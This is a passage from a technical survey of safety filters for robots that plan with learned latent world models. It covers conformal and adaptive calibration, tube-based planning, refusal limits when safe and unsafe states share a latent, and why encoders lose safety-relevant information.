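One response is to calibrate on closed-loop runs, in which the planner and filter work together. The calibration data then reflect the planner's tendency to choose actions whose danger is underestimated. But if engineers then change the threshold, the data no longer represent the system. They can avoid this by fixing the threshold and counting failures in fresh runs, which gives a valid bound on the failure rate for that combination of planner, filter and environment. Retraining the planner or filter requires new runs.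 On a real robot, it is also hard to tell whether a refused action was unsafe without carrying it out.

### Adaptive conformal inference

Another approach drops the assumption of exchangeability and adjusts the threshold while the robot is running. Gibbs and Candès introduced this idea in 2021, and *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) applies it to the reachability filters described earlier. Before each action, the filter predicts a safety value and subtracts an allowance for error. After the action, it recomputes the value from the new observation. An error occurs if the new value is lower than the prediction minus the allowance.

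The allowance is a quantile of past prediction errors, and a number α(t) determines which one. A smaller α(t) means a larger allowance. After each step the filter updates it:

α(t+1) = α(t) + λ·(α − err(t))

Here α is the target error rate, λ is a step size, and err(t) is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, an error lowers α(t) by 0.04, and a step without an error raises it by 0.01. After five steps with one error, α(t) is back at its starting value.

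If α(t) falls below zero, the allowance becomes infinite and the filter switches to its backup policy. No error can then occur, so α(t) rises again. Because α(t) cannot fall far below zero, the number of errors cannot exceed the target by much. With these settings and α(1) = 0.2, the theorem limits errors to 20% of the steps plus 17, or 217 errors in 1,000 steps. This bound holds for any sequence of observations, including one that a planner has influenced.

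The guarantee also allows errors in 27 steps of a 50-step run and doesn't limit when they occur, so all of them could happen next to an obstacle. A filter that ignored its observations and used an infinite allowance in 80% of steps, chosen at random, would also meet a 20% target in the long run. The errors are in the learned safety value, so if the encoder misses an obstacle both before and after an action, the two values may match and no error appears. Huriot and colleagues call their result a soft safety guarantee, and they do not assume that the backup policy is safe.

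The filter was tested on a simulated car that had to reach goals among fixed and movable obstacles in 1,000-step runs. With a fixed threshold, the learned safety value was negative in 140 steps per run on average. The adaptive filter reduced this to 54 steps at α = 0.5 and 20 steps at α = 0.1. The car reached 5.9 goals per run without a filter, 1.2 with the fixed threshold and between 0.8 and 1.3 with the adaptive one. The step counts measure negative learned values rather than collisions, so they don't show how much safer the car became.

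The filter in *When World Models Lie*, described in the previous section, combines both kinds of calibration. It caps the adaptive radius of its error ball at a maximum taken from calibration runs, which keeps the radius finite after a series of errors. However, the guarantee then depends on exchangeability again and must allow for steps where the error exceeds the cap.

### Planning with tubes around the predicted latents

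A filter corrects a plan after the planner has chosen it. SLS², the planner in *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026), instead accounts for prediction errors while planning. It looks for a plan that satisfies its constraints for every error within the calibrated bound. The planner's state s contains the current latent and its change from the previous latent, so it captures motion as well as position.

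1. **Error sets.** The researchers compare predicted states with the states that followed. They score each error e by eᵀΣ⁻¹e, where the matrix Σ describes how large errors usually are in each direction. For a plan of T steps, they calibrate a limit q on this score at level δ/T. All errors within the limit form an ellipsoid, the error set.
2. **Tubes.** The planner chooses a sequence of planned states together with a feedback rule, which corrects the actions when the actual state deviates from the plan. It then calculates how far errors from the error sets could push the state off course despite the feedback. The states within reach at each step form a tube around the plan.
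3. **Tightened constraints.** The constraint classifier ℓ has to rate the whole tube as safe. For the planned state at step k, this means ℓ ≥ η + m(k), where η is a calibrated threshold and m(k) is the most that ℓ could fall within the tube.
4. **Familiar states.** The tube also has to stay inside an ellipsoid that contains about 90% of the calibration states.

Suppose the state is a single number, each prediction is off by at most 0.1, and deviations grow by a factor of 1.1 per step. Without feedback, the state could be 1.6 away from the plan after ten steps. If feedback halves each deviation before the next error is added, the state stays within 0.2 of the plan. If ℓ changes by at most 2 per unit, the margin m is 0.4 with feedback, compared with 3.2 after ten steps without it. A planner without feedback might find no plan that meets the larger margin.

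SLS² uses system level synthesis, a method from control theory that optimises the feedback and the plan together. It describes the effect of an error at step j on the state at step k by a matrix Φ(k, j), and the margin is

m(k) = ‖∇ℓ·Φ(k, 0)‖ + … + ‖∇ℓ·Φ(k, k−1)‖

where ∇ℓ is the slope of the classifier at the planned state. The planner can therefore direct the feedback at deviations that would bring the robot closer to a violation. To set η, the researchers score held-out images that violate the constraint, using the threshold method above with the sign reversed.

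### What the containment theorem assumes

Under the theorem, the actual latent states and actions stay inside their tubes for all T steps with probability at least 1 − δ. In the proof, each prediction error falls outside its error set with probability at most δ/T, so the probability that any of the T errors does so is at most δ. If none does, the tubes contain the states and actions by construction.

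The theorem relies on three assumptions:

- At each step, the error score is exchangeable with the calibration scores.
- The error sets that the planner uses contain the sets that belong to the states and actions that actually occur.
- The feedback keeps the state in the tube for every error in these sets, according to a linear approximation of the predictor.

The experiments give only partial support for exchangeability. Nath and colleagues took the calibration data from the same expert runs they used to train the models, and argue that planning leads to similar transitions. But a network usually predicts its training examples better than new ones, so if the calibration transitions were also in the training set, the error sets could be too small. Restricting the planner to familiar states keeps it near the data, but doesn't stop it from choosing states and actions with unusually large errors.

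The proof has a gap because it doesn't add the error from the linear approximation to the prediction error. The predictor is a neural network, so even with a perfect world model, a deviation from the plan would not evolve exactly as the linear equation predicts. The margin m(k) also treats the classifier as linear within the tube.

The guaranteed probability can also be modest. In one task, the researchers set the error level to 0.4 for a ten-step plan. If this level applies to the whole plan, the theorem guarantees containment with at least 60% probability. If it applies to each step, the errors over ten steps sum to more than 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing. The theorem also covers only a single plan, while the robot replans after each action and so uses many plans in a run.

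Even a perfect tube would contain only latents. The theorem doesn't cover the classifier's misses or differences between real states that share a latent. A separate calibration addresses the misses, using images rendered from sampled positions.

### Results with about 35 runs per task

The researchers tested SLS² on three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must not fold its second joint too far back. In Cube, an arm must carry a cube without raising its gripper above 9 centimetres. In Rope, two arms move a rope past an obstacle shaped like a speed bump. The table shows the share of runs without a violation. The planner without tubes had the same constraints but did not allow for prediction errors. The researchers tested it with and without the restriction to familiar states.

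| Task | SLS² | Constraints without tubes | Reachability filter | No constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Cube | 94% | 25–31% | 0% | 0% |
| Rope | 100% | 69–78% | 37% | 54% |

Tubes made no difference to safety in Reacher, but they made a large difference in Cube and a clear one in Rope. SLS² reached the goal in every safe run in Reacher and Cube, but failed to reach it in 11% of the Rope runs. The reachability filter's results may reflect this particular version more than the method. In Rope, the filter did worse than no filter, and Nath and colleagues report that its value function did not distinguish safe states from unsafe ones.

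About 35 runs per task are enough to show the advantage in Cube, but not to confirm a low violation rate. After 35 runs without a violation, the true rate could still be as high as about 8% (at 95% confidence). The two violations in 35 Cube runs are compatible with a rate of up to 17%. Confirming a rate below 1% would take 299 runs without a violation.

Tubes increased planning time by at most about 10%. In Cube, each step took 0.36 seconds, which is still too slow to match the 20 actions per second in the task's training data. The researchers also used the planner, without safety constraints, to move a rope with two real robot arms.

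### Tubes in physical space

*JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) also plans with a latent world model but checks the constraints in physical space. One network converts the predicted latents into a vehicle's future position and heading, and another marks the unsafe areas in the current camera image. The system then checks whether the vehicle could enter an unsafe area, allowing for a calibrated margin of error in its predicted motion.

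Each calibration run gets one score, its largest error in any position or angle at any predicted step, relative to the usual size of such errors. The researchers used 1,000 runs and an error level of 5%, so the limit is the 951st smallest score. For a tractor with a trailer, uncertainty about the angle between them makes the tube much wider, because a small change in angle moves the end of the trailer a long way.

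After each action in a proposed plan, the safety filter checks whether the vehicle could still stop safely, with the whole tube clear of the unsafe areas. It keeps the actions before the first rejection and completes the plan with the stopping manoeuvre. The planner applies this filter to every candidate and again to the final plan, because an average of safe plans may be unsafe.

Calibrating in physical space makes the system more cautious when the encoder loses information about the vehicle's position. The predicted positions become less accurate, so the calibrated errors grow and the tubes widen, whereas an error set calibrated in latent space might not change at all. But calibrating in physical space requires recordings with the true positions, and a constraint that engineers can express in terms of positions and areas.

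A plan is guaranteed to satisfy the constraints with probability at least 95%, but only if the vehicle carries it out without replanning. The guarantee applies only at the end of each 0.2-second action, and the vehicle can move up to 30 centimetres between these points. Kim, Yuceel and colleagues point out that the tubes are not guaranteed to cover all the planner's candidates simultaneously. In the trailer task, the planner samples 3,840 candidates per cycle. If each has a 5% probability of leaving its tube, about 192 will do so, and the selected plan may be one of them. The calibration runs contain actions by experts and other controllers, so the selected plan is only assumed to be exchangeable with those runs. The guarantee also does not cover errors in the map of unsafe areas.

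The tests covered 96 parking tasks each for a simulated car, a simulated tractor with a trailer, and a car in a photorealistic reconstruction of a real car park. The system parked successfully in 84%, 82% and 99% of them, respectively, with no violations in the 288 runs. The absence of violations is compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 1% across all settings, or about 3% in any one setting. Without the filter, 34% of the trailer runs were unsafe. With the filter but without the allowance for errors, violations still occurred for both the simulated car and the tractor with a trailer, and the success rate with the trailer was 73% rather than 82%.

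### A guarantee that does not depend on learning

*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) goes further by making its guarantee independent of the learned model. The world model estimates each candidate action's progress and collision risk, but only to rank the candidates. A separate check without learned parts decides which candidates the robot may carry out, using the robot's exact dimensions, its joint and speed limits, its braking distance and a map of free space. If no candidate passes, the robot stops.

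They also calibrate the risk estimates, but they write that deployment "routinely violates" exchangeability. In their design, a calibration error can lead the robot to choose a worse action, but not one that the check forbids. The check takes 14 milliseconds on the robot, while a full decision with the world model takes about 590, so the robot can keep checking its actions even if the world model is slow or unavailable.

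The table shows results from 600 simulated episodes per version.

| Version | Task success | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Neither ranking nor check | 54% | 18% |
| Learned ranking only | 59% | 9% |
| Check only | 55% | 4% |
| Both | 62% | 3% |

The check accounts for most of the reduction in collisions. Adding the ranking raised the success rate by a statistically significant 7 percentage points, but the further drop in collisions from 4% to 3% could be due to chance.

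The risk model's reported miss rates are harder to interpret. Zhong and colleagues set each threshold to catch 90% of collisions on validation data, so even random scores should miss about 10% on test data from the same benchmark. The reported miss rate for random scores was 88%, compared with 14% for the risk model.

The guarantee depends on an accurate robot specification and map. Zhong and colleagues note that it can fail if the depth sensor misses a transparent obstacle, a load lengthens the braking distance, or a person steps into the robot's path after the check. The check also covers only dangers that engineers can describe in terms of geometry and motion. It could keep a robot arm from hitting a shelf, but it couldn't detect that an open bag of sweets is about to spill.

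## When a safe and an unsafe state share one latent

A calibrated filter may have to refuse many safe actions when safe and unsafe states share a latent. The lowest possible refusal rate depends on the latent, and a better classifier cannot lower it.

### The limit and its proof

A classifier must give two states with the same latent the same score (see the first section). The same applies to a filter's decisions about actions. Let x and x′ be two real states with the same latent z, and let r(z, a) be the filter's decision to accept or refuse action a. The decision is the same in both states, so if a is safe in x and unsafe in x′, it is wrong in one of them.

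In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian call a fiber contaminated for an action if the action is safe in some of the fiber's states and unsafe in others. The proof assumes nothing about r except its inputs, so it holds for any classifier, reachability value, barrier function or measure of ensemble disagreement. It also holds for a predictive shield, because the shield's predicted runs all start from z.

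The limit also applies to a backup policy that reads the same latent. Suppose a car's encoder records that a parked truck blocks one of two lanes, but not which lane. While the car can still stop, braking is safe in both states, so a cautious filter can protect the car, though it will cause some unnecessary stops. Once the car is going too fast to stop in time, steering left is safe in one state and steering right in the other. No action is safe in both, so even a perfectly cautious filter cannot prevent every crash.

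A filter that remembers earlier latents can sometimes tell the two states apart, but only if their histories differ. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) constructs a system where the histories never differ. The system has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and the encoder keeps only x₁. Without any input, x₁ stays at 0, while x₂ grows exponentially unless it starts at exactly 0. The system is safe as long as x₁ + x₂ is at most 1, so it stays safe forever if x₂ starts at 0, but becomes unsafe after 4.6 seconds if x₂ starts at 0.01 and grows at a rate of one per second. Both runs produce the same latents and inputs throughout, so no function of that history can distinguish them.

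The world model in this example predicts every latent exactly. A monitor that compares predicted with observed latents, like the one in *When World Models Lie*, would therefore report zero error while the system fails. If x₂ influenced x₁, the latents of the two runs would diverge, and a filter with memory could in principle infer x₂ from them.

### What the sensors missed and what the encoder dropped

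Two states can share a latent because they produce the same observation, or because the encoder maps their different observations to one latent. A different encoder reading the same observations could separate the states only in the second case. In their survey of world-model safety, Wang and colleagues call both cases state aliasing and add a third, in which the system receives the necessary information over time but doesn't combine it correctly.

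*The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) isolates the first case by testing world models that predict a phone's next screen from the current screen and an action. The researchers built 800 pairs of situations in real Android apps. In each pair, the screen and the action are identical, but the correct next screen differs because a hidden part of the phone's state differs, such as the clipboard contents or the time left on a timer. A model gets a pair right only if it predicts both outcomes correctly. The table gives the range of results for two published world models across four kinds of hidden state.

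| Input to the world model | Code2World, pairs right | gWorld, pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| Current screen and action | 0% | 0% |
| The same, with the full history | 0–51% | 0–46% |
| The same, with the hidden state as a separate network infers it from the history | 72–85% | 68–87% |
| The same, with the true hidden state | 84–100% | 85–100% |

The zeros in the first row follow from the design, because a model that returns one prediction per input cannot distinguish two cases with the same input. In the second row, the history usually contained the missing fact, but the two models had not been trained to use it, and most of the gain came only when a separate network extracted the fact. The last two rows may somewhat overstate the world models' performance, because the interface that supplies the hidden state also determines what that state implies for the action.

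These tests measured prediction rather than safety, but the same gap can matter for a guardrail. Suppose an agent is about to paste the clipboard into a public message. The clipboard holds either an address or a password, and the screen looks the same either way. A filter that reads only the screen can't block the password and still let the address through.

Robots face the same limit. In *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022) calculate an upper bound on the reward that any controller can achieve with given sensors, including for a robot avoiding obstacles with a noisy depth sensor. A robot that falls short because of such a bound needs a better sensor or a way to gather more information before it acts, and a second encoder would not help.

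### The price in refusals

Suppose 100 recorded cases share one latent and one proposed action, which is safe in 90 of them and unsafe in 10. A filter can refuse all 100, which stops 90 safe actions, or accept all 100, which lets 10 unsafe ones through. If it instead refuses each case at random with probability p, it refuses on average a share p of the safe actions and accepts a share 1 − p of the unsafe ones, so its refusal rate and miss rate still add up to 1. At p = 0.5, it refuses 45 safe actions and accepts 5 unsafe ones on average.

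Refusing all 100 is better if an accident is more than nine times as bad as a needless refusal, and accepting all of them is better if it is less than nine times as bad. Randomising is never better than the better of these two choices.

Most filters see many different latents, some of them mostly safe and others mostly unsafe. Let P(z) be the share of safe cases that have latent z, and Q(z) the share of unsafe cases that do, where z now stands for the latent together with the proposed action. If the filter accepts z with probability α(z), its refusal rate is 1 − Σ P(z)·α(z) and its miss rate is Σ Q(z)·α(z). Together they come to

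miss rate + refusal rate = 1 − Σ [P(z) − Q(z)]·α(z)

This total is smallest if the filter accepts every z for which P(z) is larger than Q(z) and refuses the rest. The sum then equals the total variation distance between the two distributions, written TV. It is the largest difference between the shares of safe and unsafe cases that fall into any one set of latents. It ranges from 0, when safe and unsafe cases have the same distribution of latents, to 1, when they never share a latent. Every filter therefore satisfies

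miss rate + refusal rate ≥ 1 − TV

At a distance of 0.6, a filter with a miss rate of 2% has to refuse at least 38% of the safe actions. Reducing those refusals to 10% at the same miss rate requires a distance of at least 0.88. The formula doesn't include the share of proposals that are unsafe, so making unsafe proposals rarer changes neither rate.

The true minimum can be much higher than this lower bound. Suppose a camera produces only three different images. Image A appears in 60% of safe cases and no unsafe ones, image B in 40% of safe cases and 40% of unsafe ones, and image C in 60% of unsafe cases and no safe ones. For each of four encoders, the table shows the lowest refusal rate that any filter can achieve with a miss rate of at most 2%.

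| Encoder | Total variation distance | Lowest refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps all three images apart | 0.6 | 38% |
| Merges B with C | 0.6 | 39% |
| Merges A with B | 0.6 | 95% |
| Merges A with C | 0 | 98% |

The third encoder has the same distance as the first two, but it mixes the clearly safe images with the ambiguous ones. Accepting A now means accepting 40% of the unsafe cases, so at a miss rate of 2% a filter has to refuse nearly everything.

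### Encoding cannot add information, but it can make training easier

No encoder in the table has a larger distance than the images themselves, and no encoder can. Each set of latents corresponds to the set of observations that the encoder maps into it, with the same shares of safe and unsafe cases, so any separation that is possible with latents is already possible with observations. This is the data-processing inequality. *Beyond Blackwell* (van Rooyen, 2026) shows that a version of it holds for any decision problem, in that processing the data first never reduces the lowest risk a decision maker can achieve. This remains true if the decision maker may use only fair or unbiased rules. Van Rooyen leaves limits on computation to future work.

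Limits on training data also matter. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, confirm that encoding never helps the best possible classifier, but prove that it can help a trained one. They consider two classes of data, each forming a round cloud, and a classifier that estimates the centre of each cloud from examples and assigns each new point to the class with the nearer centre. They show that for any finite number of examples, some encoder reduces this classifier's error.

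With 10,000 numbers per example, 50 examples per class, and a best possible error rate of 2.3%, their formula gives the trained classifier an error rate of about 35%. If an encoder reduces each example to 100 numbers without bringing the two class centres closer together, the error rate falls to about 4%. The encoder adds no information, but it removes noise that the classifier would otherwise need many more examples to overcome.

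A high refusal rate can therefore have two causes. If safe and unsafe states share latents, only a different encoder or a better sensor can help. If their latents differ but the classifier has not learned to tell them apart, more examples or a larger network may be enough.

### Latents that almost coincide

A neural encoder rarely maps two different images to exactly the same vector. More often the two latents are extremely close, so the proof above doesn't strictly apply. But for most classifiers, the score changes by at most some constant K per unit of distance in latent space, so the scores of two latents at distance d differ by at most K·d. For K = 10 and d = 0.0001, the difference is at most 0.001, and a filter separates the two cases only if its threshold lies between the two scores.

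A steeper classifier can widen the gap, but it would undo the smoothing that helped the barrier filter by Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, and it also amplifies sensor noise. Suppose noise spreads each latent normally around its usual position, with standard deviation σ. If the safe and unsafe latents are 4σ apart, the best possible filter with a 2% miss rate refuses about 3% of the safe cases. At 2σ it refuses 52%, at 1σ 85%, and at a tenth of σ 97%. A steeper classifier cannot improve on these figures.

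The limit on refusals therefore depends on how far apart the latents are relative to the noise. If an encoder places two states a millionth of a unit apart, it preserves the difference between them, but that difference is almost useless to a filter on a real robot.

### Counting overlap in recorded data

Engineers usually don't know the distributions P and Q, and estimating them for latents with hundreds of dimensions takes a huge amount of data. They can't look for shared latents directly either, because in a continuous latent space no two recordings have exactly the same latent. The fiber defect is the largest drop in safety among the states on one fiber. With labels that say only "safe" or "unsafe", it reaches its maximum as soon as one fiber contains both safe and unsafe states, so it cannot rank encoders.

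Mootz, Amani and Akhavian therefore group similar cases. They divide the latents into clusters and the actions into bins, and call each combination of a cluster and a bin a cell. The overlap is the share of safe recordings whose cell also contains at least one hazard, meaning an action from which the backup policy cannot recover. In this example, 1,000 safe recordings and 200 hazards fall into four cells:

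| Cell | Safe recordings | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 0 |
| 2 | 300 | 1 |
| 3 | 200 | 60 |
| 4 | 100 | 139 |

Cells 2, 3 and 4 contain hazards, so the overlap is (300 + 200 + 100)/1,000, or 60%.

The paper proves that the overlap is the lowest possible refusal rate for a filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no recorded hazard. Such a filter must refuse every cell that contains a hazard, because accepting the cell would mean accepting the hazard. It therefore also refuses all the safe recordings in those cells, and their share is the overlap by definition. A filter that refuses only these cells achieves the minimum.

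The overlap is a strict measure. In the example, one hazard makes the filter refuse all 300 safe recordings in cell 2. A filter that accepted this cell would miss 0.5% of the hazards but refuse 30% of the safe recordings instead of 60%. With fixed cells, the overlap tends to rise as engineers collect more data, since each new hazard can fall in a cell that had none.

The overlap also depends on the number of cells. It is 100% if all recordings share one cell and zero if each has its own. The analyst has to choose a number in between, so a single overlap figure means little on its own. Comparing encoders with the same number of cells is more useful, especially if their ranking stays the same when that number changes.

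The overlap also does not limit the filters that engineers would use, because a trained classifier takes the latent itself as input and can separate safe from unsafe cases within a cell. If the states in a cell have clearly different latents, a good classifier can reject far fewer safe actions than the overlap suggests.

### Three encoders in a maze

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian compared three encoders in the simulated maze from the previous section, where a planner steers the ball to a goal. The walls stay in place, but the block appears in one of seven positions, chosen at random for each episode. The encoders receive camera images and the ball's position and velocity, but only the images show the block. Each action consists of five pushes.

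The three designs use the safety labels in different places:

- The planner latent comes from a world model trained without safety labels. Only the classifier on top of it learns from them.
- The jointly trained latent comes from the same kind of world model, but its training also rewards predicting the labels from the latent and the action.
- The safety latent comes from a separate, smaller encoder that learns only from safety labels and braking times. The planner continues to use the original world model, so the extra encoder doesn't affect its predictions.

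The researchers trained the same kind of small classifier on each latent and calibrated every filter to a 2% miss rate. They also created 600 pairs of scenes. Both scenes in a pair have the same ball, goal and action, but the block is in a different place, which makes the action hazardous in one scene and safe in the other.

| | Planner latent | Jointly trained latent | Safety latent |
|---|---|---|---|
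| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Hazards caused by the block accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Scene pairs decided correctly | 0% | 10% | 86% |

The overlap figures are for 100 clusters and 9 action bins, so an average cell contains about 107 of the 96,000 training recordings, 18 of them hazards. If the cells were unrelated to safety, nearly every cell would contain a hazard and the overlap would be close to 100%. By this measure, the first two latents are little better than random grouping. With 200 clusters, the overlaps fall to about 85%, 80% and 37%, and with 50 they rise to about 98%, 100% and 53%. The safety latent has the lowest overlap each time, but the order of the other two changes.

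The scene pairs are the clearest evidence that the planner latent lacks information about the block. In that latent, the typical distance between the two scenes of a pair is about 0.00001 times the typical distance between hazard scenes from different pairs. The ratio is about 0.01 for the jointly trained latent and 0.88 for the safety latent. The camera images differ within every pair, so the encoder lost this information.

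As a result, the planner-latent filter makes the same decision in both scenes of all 600 pairs, refusing the action in 484 pairs and accepting it in 116. Its refusal rate on these pairs is 81% and its miss rate is 19%. The two rates add up to 100%, which follows from the formula when the total variation distance is zero.

This filter on the planner latent still met its 2% bound because most hazards involved the walls. An engineer who checked only the overall miss rate would have thought it as safe as the filter on the safety latent, although it accepted five times as many of the block hazards. It refused 85% of the block hazards, but it cannot have detected the hazards themselves. It presumably refused fast or risky-looking pushes wherever the block was, which would also explain why it refused so many safe ones.

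The refusal rates are harder to interpret. For comparison, the researchers trained the same classifier on the full state, which includes the block's exact position. Nothing is missing from this input, yet the filter refused 26% of the safe actions, compared with 16% on the safety latent. This is the effect that Turgeman and Tirer describe: the safety encoder cannot add information to the full state, but it can make that information easier for a classifier to learn from. The gap between 30% and 16% therefore reflects both what the planner latent lost and how hard it was to train a classifier on it. The researchers note that their figures do not establish how well the best possible classifier would perform on each latent.

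The total variation distance over all hazards would not have revealed the problem either. Like the miss rate, it is an average, so a rare type of hazard that the latent omits entirely has little effect on it. Every trained filter gives a lower limit for the distance, which is 1 minus the sum of the filter's miss rate and refusal rate. The planner-latent filter, calibrated to a 10% miss rate, refused 10.5% of the safe actions, so the distance for that latent is at least about 0.8. For the safety latent, calibration at 5% gives a lower limit of about 0.84. Based on these limits alone, the two latents could be almost equally good.

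The safety latent's advantage grew as the calibration became stricter. At a miss rate of 0.2%, its filter refused 28% of the safe actions, compared with 67% for the planner latent and 64% for the jointly trained one. At a miss rate of 20%, all three refused about 4%. A filter that is allowed frequent misses can let through the unsafe actions that are hardest to detect, but at a low miss rate it has to refuse them, along with all the safe actions it cannot distinguish from them.

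### The planner with each filter

The researchers then let the planner steer the ball with each filter in 150 episodes. In 109 of these, the ball could reach the goal without getting past the block. For those 109 episodes, the table gives the share in which the ball reached the goal and the share in which the filter kept it from getting there within 60 actions. It also gives the share of all 150 episodes that ended in a collision.

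| Filter | Reached the goal | Stopped by the filter | Hit a wall | Hit the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 0% | 37% | 11% |
| Full state | 74% | 22% | 3% | 0% |
| Planner latent | 39% | 61% | 1% | 3% |
| Jointly trained latent | 32% | 68% | 0% | 1% |
| Safety latent | 72% | 22% | 6% | 1% |

With the filter on the safety latent, the planner reached as many goals as it did without a filter and had far fewer collisions. The filters on the other two latents prevented collisions mainly by stopping the ball. This may be why the ball rarely hit the block with the filter on the planner latent, even though that filter could not detect the block. A ball that keeps braking seldom gets near the block, so the filter's failure to detect it might have caused more collisions with a planner that triggered less braking.

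The filter on the safety latent had the most wall collisions of the four, about 9 in 150 episodes, compared with one or two for the filter on the planner latent. In this test, it used a different classifier, the one trained together with the encoder. On the recorded data, that classifier rejected 19% of the safe actions and classified 79% of the scene pairs correctly, slightly worse than the classifier in the earlier comparison.

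All these results come from one maze and one type of world model, and the encoders differ in more than their training labels. The planner latent has 192 numbers and comes from a transformer, while the safety latent has 20 and comes from a convolutional network. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the improvement comes from the separate training and how much from the architecture. The joint training used only one weight on the safety labels, and a higher weight might have kept more of the block. The planner latent and the jointly trained latent each come from a single training run, so the difference between 39% and 32% of goals reached may be due to chance.

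## Why encoders lose safety information and how to keep it

In the maze experiment, every camera image showed the block, but the planner's latent did not record it. The training objective largely determines what an encoder drops, because the encoder learns to keep whatever lowers its loss. In most world models, that loss has no safety term. If the sensors did not capture the information, no objective can put it into the latent, although training can still teach the robot safer behaviour.

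### What each training objective leaves out

Many world models, including the Dreamer systems, train a decoder to rebuild the image from the latent. The loss is usually the squared error summed over all pixels, so a detail's weight depends on how many pixels it changes and by how much. Suppose an image has 64 × 64 pixels with brightness values between 0 and 1, and the latent can hold one number. If the lighting varies between images with a standard deviation of 0.05, recording it reduces the average loss by 4,096 × 0.05², or about 10. If a cable covering 9 pixels with a contrast of 0.5 lies on the floor in half of the images, recording its presence reduces the average loss by only about 0.6. The encoder will therefore record the lighting and leave out the cable, even though only the cable can trip the robot.

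Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, measured this effect in image classification. They reduced small photographs to the patterns that account for 90% of the pixel variance, which reconstruction learns first. A classifier trained on these images reached 45% accuracy. One trained on only the lowest-variance patterns, which account for about 20% of the variance, reached 55%. Training for longer recovers some of the neglected detail. Hiding parts of the image during training also does, though how much it helps depends on the shape of the mask and on the dataset. *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* (2022) similarly suggests that models trained on pixels fail to separate objects in real scenes because they at first mainly learn low-level features such as colour statistics. Neither paper tested safety,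 but a small hazard in a cluttered scene also accounts for little of the pixel variance.

Other methods train the encoder to give similar latents to two images that should mean the same thing, instead of training it to reconstruct an image. Engineers often create the second image by cropping, recolouring or mirroring the first. The encoder learns to ignore whatever these changes alter. Recolouring makes it less sensitive to lighting, but also to whether a hotplate glows red. Mirroring teaches it to treat an obstacle on the left like one on the right.

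A third objective is to predict the next latent. The encoder produces the targets as well as the inputs, so it can lower the loss by recording only what is easy to predict. Suppose one number in the latent has variance 1 and records whether somebody's hand is over the hotplate, which changes at random from step to step. Even the best predictor has an average squared error of 1 on this number. If the encoder instead uses the number for the position of the robot's arm, which the predictor can forecast exactly, the error is zero, but the latent no longer records the hand, which a safety filter may need to react to.

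Planners such as MuZero and TD-MPC learn latents for predicting rewards and the value of future states. Wang and colleagues point out that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in a variable that determines which action is safe. For example, a robot rewarded only for melting wax does not need to record a towel beside the hotplate to predict its reward. Engineers can train the latent model to predict safety violations as well as rewards, as in *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation*. This encourages the encoder to keep information that helps predict the violations in the training data, but not signs of other hazards.

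### Preventing collapse is not enough

Next-latent prediction also has a trivial solution. If the encoder maps every image to the same latent, the predictor can reach zero loss by repeating that latent. Researchers call this representational collapse and add a regulariser to the loss to prevent it. One such regulariser, SIGReg, projects a batch of latents onto many random directions and penalises any difference between the projected values and a standard normal distribution. Identical latents incur a large penalty because they all have the same projected value along each direction.

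SIGReg requires the latents to be spread out, but it doesn't specify what the differences between them must represent. An encoder can meet this requirement by encoding lighting or the position of the arm while omitting the temperature of the wax. Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026) prove in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* that the omitted information can be what a controller needs to prevent an accident. JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture) is LeCun's name for models that predict latents instead of pixels.

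The proof concerns unstable modes, directions in which a small deviation grows unless a controller corrects it, such as the tilt of a pole balanced on a cart. In one of the paper's examples, a deviation grows by a factor of 1.25 per step in one of the state's two directions and shrinks to 0.85 times its size per step in the other. If the encoder records only the shrinking direction, scaled to a standard normal distribution, the predictor can forecast the latent perfectly and the latent satisfies SIGReg, so the training loss is as low as it can be. But a deviation of 0.01 in the growing direction exceeds 1 after 21 steps without changing the latent.

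The training data can make this outcome more likely. In the example, the starting states vary 30 times as much in the stable direction as in the unstable one. Toso and colleagues consider this realistic because a policy that avoids accidents rarely moves far in a dangerous direction. Carefully collected data can therefore underrepresent the most important information.

The theorem shows that such systems and datasets exist, but not that training always ends this way. It assumes a linear system and a linear encoder whose latent has fewer dimensions than the state. A companion result shows that a controller reading only latents can stabilise a linear system if and only if the system is detectable, meaning that the sequence of latents reveals every direction of the state that does not decay by itself.

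### Reconstructing the robot's actions

Toso and colleagues address this loss by training the encoder on a second task, in which another network reconstructs all the actions between the first and last latents of a short recording from those two latents. If the encoder dropped a direction along which the actions had changed the state, different action sequences could produce the same two latents, and the network could not determine which sequence the robot had carried out.

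For linear systems, exact reconstruction provably preserves every direction the actions can reach within the recording, provided the recorded actions vary enough. Longer recordings emphasise the unstable directions. In the example above, a push that moves the state equally in both directions leaves a deviation about 47 times as large in the unstable direction as in the other after ten steps.

Exact reconstruction is often impossible because it requires the actions to contain no more numbers than the state. In the paper's point maze, three actions of two numbers each make six unknowns, but the state has only four numbers. Toso and colleagues therefore use the reconstruction error as one term in the loss and do not require it to reach zero.

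The table compares SIGReg with action reconstruction. Both models in each row used the same prediction loss, and each figure comes from ten trials.

| Task and controller | SIGReg | Action reconstruction | Exact simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole, linear controller | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Balancing a pole, cross-entropy method | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Point maze, cross-entropy method | 90% | 90% | 100% |
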